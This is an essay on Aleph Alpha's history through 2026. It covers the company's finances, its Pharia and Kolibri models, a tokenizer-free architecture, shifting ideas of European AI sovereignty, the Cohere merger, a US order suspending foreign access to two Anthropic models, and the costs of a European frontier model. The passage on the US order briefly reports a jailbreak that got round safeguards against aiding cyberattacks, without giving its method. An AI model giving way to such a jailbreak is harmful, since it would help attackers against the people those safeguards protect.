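Aleph Alpha beat its 2024 sales target by more than half, although some of those sales may have come from orders its investors had promised. Its loss that year was small partly because interest and other operating income brought in €13.3 million. In 2025 revenue grew by a third but fell far short of the plan. Staff costs rose from €13 million to €32 million, and the company's cash fell by €25 million to €68 million. Aleph Alpha had avoided enormous training bills by leaving the model race, but it was not yet profitable.

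### Pharia and the method without a tokenizer

The company released two new language models with the operating system. Each Pharia-1-LLM model had 7 billion parameters, a tenth of Luminous-supreme's, and could work in seven languages. One followed users' preferences flexibly, and the company had adjusted the other for sensitive subjects. The company also published its training code, as The Decoder reported. In *Introducing Pharia-1-LLM*, Aleph Alpha emphasised that its training data complied with European copyright and privacy law, and said the models were comparable to leading open ones of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

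Maginative's *Aleph Alpha Releases Pharia* reports that the Pharia models often trailed Meta's Llama in evaluations, and that in one test the version for sensitive subjects gave unsafe answers more often than a Llama model of similar size. To its credit, Aleph Alpha published these results itself. The software developer Durner (2024) summarised complaints that the models were hard to install and could take in only about 8,000 tokens at a time. The licence permitted research and teaching but no commercial use, so a manufacturer that wanted a free model to run on its own machines was better off with Llama. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) reports that the company tried again two years later with an open-weight model for German organisations.

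Its researchers had a more original idea about how a model processes text. Ordinary language models use a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed list. Developers compile the list before training from character sequences that are frequent in their data. Common English words usually get their own token, but a long German administrative term, a chemical name or a word from a smaller language may break into many fragments. Such text takes more computation, because the model does a round of computation for every token, and the model has to derive the meaning from fragments. A developer who later trains the model on Finnish or on medical reports can change its parameters but normally keeps the old list.

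The method in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) does away with the list. It works in three steps:

1. The program splits the text at the spaces. A small model, the encoder, reads the characters of each word and condenses them into one vector, which is a row of numbers.
2. A much larger model takes in these vectors, one per word, and predicts a vector for the next word.
3. A second small model, the decoder, turns that prediction back into characters and writes the word out one character at a time.

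If a tokenizer breaks *Grundstücksverkehrsgenehmigung*, the permit for a land sale, into eight tokens, an ordinary model runs in full eight times to process it. In the new design, the large model runs once, and only the small models process the individual letters. The encoder can also process words that nobody anticipated when the system was designed.

The researchers trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and compared them with tokenizer-based models that used the same amount of compute. Both kinds did equally well on standard tasks. The new design handled altered text, such as misspellings, significantly better and learned more from further training on data unlike the original, including languages that had been rare in it. However, it needs more parameters for the same compute, and therefore more memory. Splitting text at spaces also does not suit Chinese, which has no spaces between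 words.

This advanced one of Andrulis's aims. Users of a foreign model inherit its token list, and a design like this could let a hospital or a small country adapt a model more thoroughly. But the result is little evidence that Aleph Alpha could compete at the frontier, as equal performance for equal compute gives no advantage to a company with less compute. Aleph Alpha was also not the only developer working on this approach. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reviews models that read bytes or characters directly, from ByT5 in 2022 onwards, and several of them also group small units into larger ones.

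### Sovereignty without a European model

In September 2025 the consultancy Roland Berger and Aleph Alpha published *AI sovereignty*, a white paper for industrial companies. It begins much as Andrulis had in 2023. Non-European companies supply more than 80% of the digital products, services and intellectual property used in the EU, and in 2024 Europe developed three major AI models, while the United States developed 40 and China 15. Daniel Rohrhirsch, a senior partner at the consultancy, warned that companies relying on foreign platforms for core AI give up their data, value and edge.

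The remedy is different. Sovereignty now rests on four pillars:

- Trust by design means that a company can explain and audit its AI.
- Control over data and infrastructure allows it to run the system on its own premises or, where necessary, on machines with no outside connection at all.
- Domain-specific tuning adapts a model to the company's field.
- Modular integration connects AI to existing machines and software in separate parts, and the authors advise companies to avoid lock-in, where changing supplier becomes too costly.

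A factory in Stuttgart could satisfy all four pillars with an American or Chinese open-weight model. The white paper still lists the shortage of European models as a concern, but the four pillars would not end it.

Andrulis distinguished four kinds of sovereignty in 2023. The white paper keeps two of them, data and operational sovereignty, almost unchanged as control over data and infrastructure. It narrows algorithmic sovereignty to tuning and auditing a system that somebody else may have designed. Sovereignty in value creation, which in 2023 was about whether Europe would earn money from AI itself, is now mostly about manufacturers protecting their know-how and becoming more productive.

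The new version of sovereignty is better for companies that use AI. Software that lets a customer replace one model with another is closer to the lasting structure Andrulis called for in 2023 than any single European LLM could be. It also fits his argument about responsibility, which never depended on where a model came from.

But as an argument about Europe, it drops the central claim that the continent must be able to build these models itself. A company can switch models only as long as someone keeps publishing good ones, and the four pillars do not ensure that anyone in Europe will. A customer that connected a hosted American model to PhariaAI would be as dependent on a US company as before, at least for that part of its work.

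The white paper was also marketing. Roland Berger sells advice on adopting AI, and Aleph Alpha sold the kind of modular software the paper recommends, as it had sold European models when Andrulis recommended those. The company's definition of sovereignty changed with its product, though that does not make either argument wrong.

### Andrulis gives up the company

By the time the white paper appeared, Andrulis shared the management of Aleph Alpha. On 24 July 2025 the company named Reto Spörri co-chief executive (Aleph Alpha, 2025). Spörri came from the Schwarz Group, where he had run Lidl's online business and sat on the divisional board of Schwarz Digits, the group's technology arm. Aleph Alpha had grown to more than 300 employees and had multi-year contracts with the Federal Employment Agency and the armed forces' IT provider. Andrulis spoke of "a new chapter" and planned to present the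 strategy at a company event on 9 September, but the company postponed the event and later cancelled it.

That autumn he gave up his management post with immediate effect. Aleph Alpha said he would become chairman of the board and continue to support the team. Spörri and Ilhan Scheer, who had come from the consultancy Accenture, took over the business. The announcement contained no statement from Andrulis, and Handelsblatt had the impression that the company had pushed him aside, according to heise online. Both the Schwarz Group and Aleph Alpha continued to pay Spörri. A year earlier Andrulis had said he chose investors who would not impose "strategic limitations" on the company.

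The Schwarz Group had its own plans for sovereignty. It wants Stackit, its sovereign cloud service, to compete with Amazon and Microsoft. A sovereign cloud provides computing under the law and control of the customer's own country or region. Experts in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, including Roth, thought such infrastructure might offer Aleph Alpha far more than the model race. Moving into infrastructure would also make the company one supplier within a retail group's technology business.

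In January 2026 the new managers cut about 50 jobs, up to a sixth of the previous summer's workforce. They told the press that the company still intended to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology (Nemitz, 2026, *Aleph Alpha cuts around 50 jobs*).

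## The sale to Cohere, the US cut-off order and the European response, 2026

Andrulis founded another company, the Frankfurt-based CNTR, in February 2026, a few months after giving up the management of Aleph Alpha. Its only investor is Roland Berger, the consultancy that published the white paper on AI sovereignty with Aleph Alpha. Stefan Schaible, Roland Berger's global managing partner, also became CNTR's chief operating officer.

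The name CNTR refers to centaur chess, in which teams of humans and computers often beat either playing alone. Andrulis wants to apply the idea to knowledge work. In Roland Berger's *Jonas Andrulis introduces CNTR and appoints former Apple researcher as CTO* (2026), he said that most AI systems reduce people to "temporary gap-fillers" and called this a dead end. CNTR is developing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) that can stop and ask a person a clarifying question. The company expects this to reduce invented answers, according to Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha’s former CEO lures Apple engineer from US*.

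According to Roland Berger's *Jonas Andrulis launches new AI startup* (2026), customers can use CNTR's software with whatever technology they already have. Alejandro Molina, the chief technology officer, came from Apple and had once worked at Aleph Alpha. He thinks language models are "becoming a commodity". If he is right, it hardly matters who makes them as long as they remain available. Neither launch announcement mentions sovereignty or dependence on American suppliers. Andrulis and Schaible appeared at the Tech Europe conference on 1 June, in a session called "Andrulis After Aleph Alpha". Eleven days later, the US government cut off foreign access to two American models.

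### A Canadian company buys Aleph Alpha

By then Aleph Alpha had found a buyer in Cohere, a Toronto company that develops language models for businesses and governments. It announced the plan to join forces on 24 April. The Schwarz Group promised €500 million, or about $600 million, in "structured financing" for Cohere's next funding round. The two companies would also offer their products on Schwarz's cloud service STACKIT, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026).

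Handelsblatt put the combined company's value at roughly $20 billion and reported that Cohere's shareholders would get about 90% of it and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* called the deal "effectively a Cohere acquisition in merger framing". At that valuation, Aleph Alpha's 10% would be worth about $2 billion, more than three times what the company was reportedly worth the previous autumn. But its owners are to receive shares in a private company, and those shares may turn out to be worth much more or less.

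Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, while Heidelberg remains a research centre. Ilhan Scheer, co-chief executive of Aleph Alpha, will become Cohere's chief operating officer. Regulators still had to approve the deal, as Potter reported in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (2026).

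Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, predicted that "a global AI champion" would emerge. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, placed the deal among efforts by countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea to avoid relying entirely on the United States or China. There is also a good commercial argument for the deal, because Cohere still trains large models, which Aleph Alpha had mostly stopped doing, and can spread the cost over more customers. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, put Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million this year. Aleph Alpha's revenue was €41.5 million in 2025.

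The deal also means that Aleph Alpha will no longer be an independent European company. According to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany’s Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play*, a person familiar with the deal said Cohere would stay under majority Canadian control and keep its intellectual property in Canada. When Cohere completed the first part of its funding round on 29 October, the Canadian government agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion, nearly twice Schwarz's commitment. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reports that Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030.

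Cohere was aiming for a valuation of C$35.7 billion, or about $25.5 billion. If Schwarz spent all of its $600 million on shares at that price, it would get about 2.4% of the company, in addition to its part of Aleph Alpha's tenth. That would not give a German investor control, so German customers will have to rely on the "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" that Cohere (2026) promised when it signed the agreement.

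For a ministry worried about the US government, the deal is probably an improvement because it keeps a well-funded supplier outside the United States. It does much less to address Andrulis's economic argument, because most of Cohere's earnings will go to shareholders who did not come from Aleph Alpha.

Aleph Alpha released one more model of its own, Kolibri, on 3 October, before the deal closed. It works in German and English. As a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it costs less to run than its full size suggests. Anyone can download it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, unlike the licence for the Pharia models. The Apache licence is irrevocable, so a new owner could stop developing Kolibri but could not take it away from existing users.

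### The order of 12 June

Export controls let a government legally forbid the supply of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and the United States had long used them for chips. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Several accounts describe it as the first export control aimed at particular AI models, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

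Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because all its customers share one cloud service, and it would have had to distinguish, for example, a German working in Ohio from an American working in Berlin. Its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that it was about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with things like cyberattacks. Amazon researchers had found such a method, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall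 a commercial product.

Access returned in stages, starting two weeks after the order, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5, the more powerful model, went first to American organisations, and Anthropic still had to settle with the government when its international partners could have it. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department, particularly about foreign users. European customers therefore could not tell what might trigger another order.

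In his early case for European AI, Andrulis had hardly mentioned the danger that Washington could cut Europe off from a model. That danger was hypothetical until June, when Washington cut off access because it was worried about one model's safeguards, not because of a quarrel with Europe. US allies were not exempt.

The practical damage was limited. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have rebuilt their work around it, and they could go back to an older Anthropic model the same evening. American customers also lost access. The order in which access returned is more worrying for Europe, because American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. If staged access like this becomes normal, European companies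 may regularly get the best models later than their American competitors, even if they never lose the ones they already have.

Cohere told reporters that it had received a "huge number" of enquiries after the order. Its co-founder Nick Frosst argued in BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?* that customers cannot build on technology from one country if that country occasionally shuts them out. He is right about American models, although he was selling the alternative, and a German authority that bought everything from Cohere would also depend on one foreign country.

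France and Germany published a joint definition of digital sovereignty the same month, at the opening of the VivaTech trade fair in Paris. BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026) presents it as the next step after a summit in November 2025, so the work had begun well before the order. On 2 July three German officials published proposals in *Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe* (Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus, 2026). They count the ability to develop key technologies, as well as to use them, as part of sovereignty. The four pillars of the 2025 white paper had left out the ability to develop them.

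### Four ways to supply a model

Suppose a German city uses a language model to draft decisions on building applications. The files contain names, floor plans and sometimes personal financial details. The city could get its model in four ways, and four things could go wrong with each.

| Supply | The US bars foreign access to American models | The US stops exporting AI chips | A foreign authority demands the data | A foreign company buys the supplier |
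|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted American model | Stops at once | Keeps running in the supplier's American data centres | The supplier may have to hand the data over | The new owner can change or end the service |
| American or Chinese open-weight model on the city's own servers | Keeps running, but new versions may not arrive | Keeps running until the city needs new machines | The developer has no data to hand over | Keeps running, but new versions may not arrive |
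| European model, hosted in Europe by its developer on Nvidia chips | Keeps running | Keeps running, but the developer struggles to expand or train a successor | Largely protected if the developer has no American business | The new owner can change or end the service |
| Cohere model on STACKIT | Keeps running | Keeps running, but Schwarz and Cohere struggle to expand | Schwarz holds the data in Germany | Depends on Schwarz's contract with Cohere |

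The hosted American model fails the first test but does best on the second, a stop on chip exports. Such a stop would leave American data centres with more chips, so it would most hurt customers who had invested in European suppliers. A government that wants protection from both kinds of order needs machines in Europe and enough chips in stock to last some years.

Only the open-weight model on the city's own servers keeps working through all four events. However, the city must buy the machines and employ people who can run them, and the model becomes outdated. The hardware needed depends on the model's size. At one byte per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 30 gigabytes and fits on a single A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least thirteen such chips just to hold its weights. Goldman notes that Chinese open-weight models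 also raise concerns about bias towards the Chinese government's views. Such bias matters far more for a history lesson than for a garage extension.

Aleph Alpha is an example of the last column. European ownership protects customers only until the owners sell. If regulators approve the merger, customers who signed with the Heidelberg company in 2025 will have a supplier controlled from Canada.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said that the company cannot observe the data passing through its models or shut them off, which is the best argument for its approach. He added, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*, that Cohere has "no external dependencies other than chips". His assurance is strongest when the customer runs the model itself. SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026) reports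 that the joint product will be a hosted service on STACKIT. The city would therefore depend on Schwarz instead of an American cloud company. That is a gain under German law, but Schwarz also runs Lidl supermarkets in the United States, which might give American courts some leverage over the group.

The city could use the best hosted model every day and keep a smaller open-weight model on its own machine for emergencies. Software that can switch between models, like Aleph Alpha's PhariaAI, makes this easier. The drafts would get worse during a cut-off, but the planning office would keep working.

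### What a European frontier model would cost

A fallback of that kind is cheap, but a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at a given time, is expensive. Jakob Uszkoreit, Gomez and six others wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Uszkoreit put the cost of a European effort at €50 billion. That is about 450 times the equity Aleph Alpha raised in 2023, and no European start-up has raised anything close to it, but it comes to only about €110 per EU resident. Governments could plausibly spend that much together, though a company like Aleph Alpha probably could not.

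American companies spend far more. Amazon alone plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Fortune reported in October. Schwarz's $600 million equals about one day of that spending, though Amazon's total also includes warehouses. The United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power, according to data from the research group Epoch AI cited in Fortune (2026).

Mistral, Europe's leading developer, has nevertheless grown quickly. It raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of more than €21 billion, up from almost €12 billion a year earlier. In late October it published the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Andrulis warned in 2024 that Mistral's founders might regret raising so much money, but so far investors have continued to offer them more. Mistral's €3 billion and the roughly €4.7 billion that Cohere is seeking together come to less than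 a sixth of Uszkoreit's figure.

On 19 October the German government announced an agreement with Nvidia, the market leader, to get more computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came to Berlin for the announcement. Germany would reportedly spend hundreds of millions to bring Nvidia chips into the country for training models and for use in industry and robotics, with Siemens and Deutsche Telekom taking part. Supporters said the agreement was important for German sovereignty.

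In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), Patrick Glauner of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology called it unrealistic to do without Nvidia at present, but warned against mistaking the German government's partnership with the company for technological sovereignty. He also thought hundreds of millions far too little. Björn Ommer, who leads a computer vision research group at LMU Munich, called the agreement a bridge that should lead to other chip suppliers and to European expertise. He argued that a country that refuses the best chips today also loses the chance to develop its own AI.

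Neither Glauner nor Ommer wanted Europe to put all its effort into the largest language models. Glauner preferred efficient models and industrial applications, where German companies have valuable data, and considered capital and entrepreneurship scarcer than computing power. Ommer pointed out that a frontier language model remains expensive after training, because somebody has to run it and secure it. Both positions are close to the one Andrulis reached in 2024, when he gave up competing with OpenAI on models.

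Falling costs help those who want something less than the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The German project Soofi, a consortium of research institutes and start-ups, shows how much a modest effort can now achieve. Its open-weight model Soofi S has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion work on each token, and the consortium trained it on 27 trillion tokens, according to *Soofi Announces Model for Industrial AI in Europe*. Counting only the active parameters, the usual rule gives:

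6 × 3 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 4.9 × 10²³ operations

That is about twice what Luminous-supreme needed. Aleph Alpha's 2022 cluster could have done it in roughly three months. Soofi S needs less than a twentieth of Luminous-supreme's computation to process each token. The consortium reports that Soofi S leads open models of its size in German and is among the best in English.

Cheaper training lets Europe make its own fallback models for a tiny fraction of €50 billion and replace them as they become outdated. It does not close the gap with the best American models, because American companies benefit from the same advances and have far more chips.

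Soofi's backers want more than a fallback. Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association said in Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe* that whoever controls the foundation models controls "a central part of future digital value creation". Andrulis made nearly the same argument in 2022. His new company's chief technology officer now calls these models a commodity. If Molina is right, controlling them will earn Europe much less than Bienert expects.
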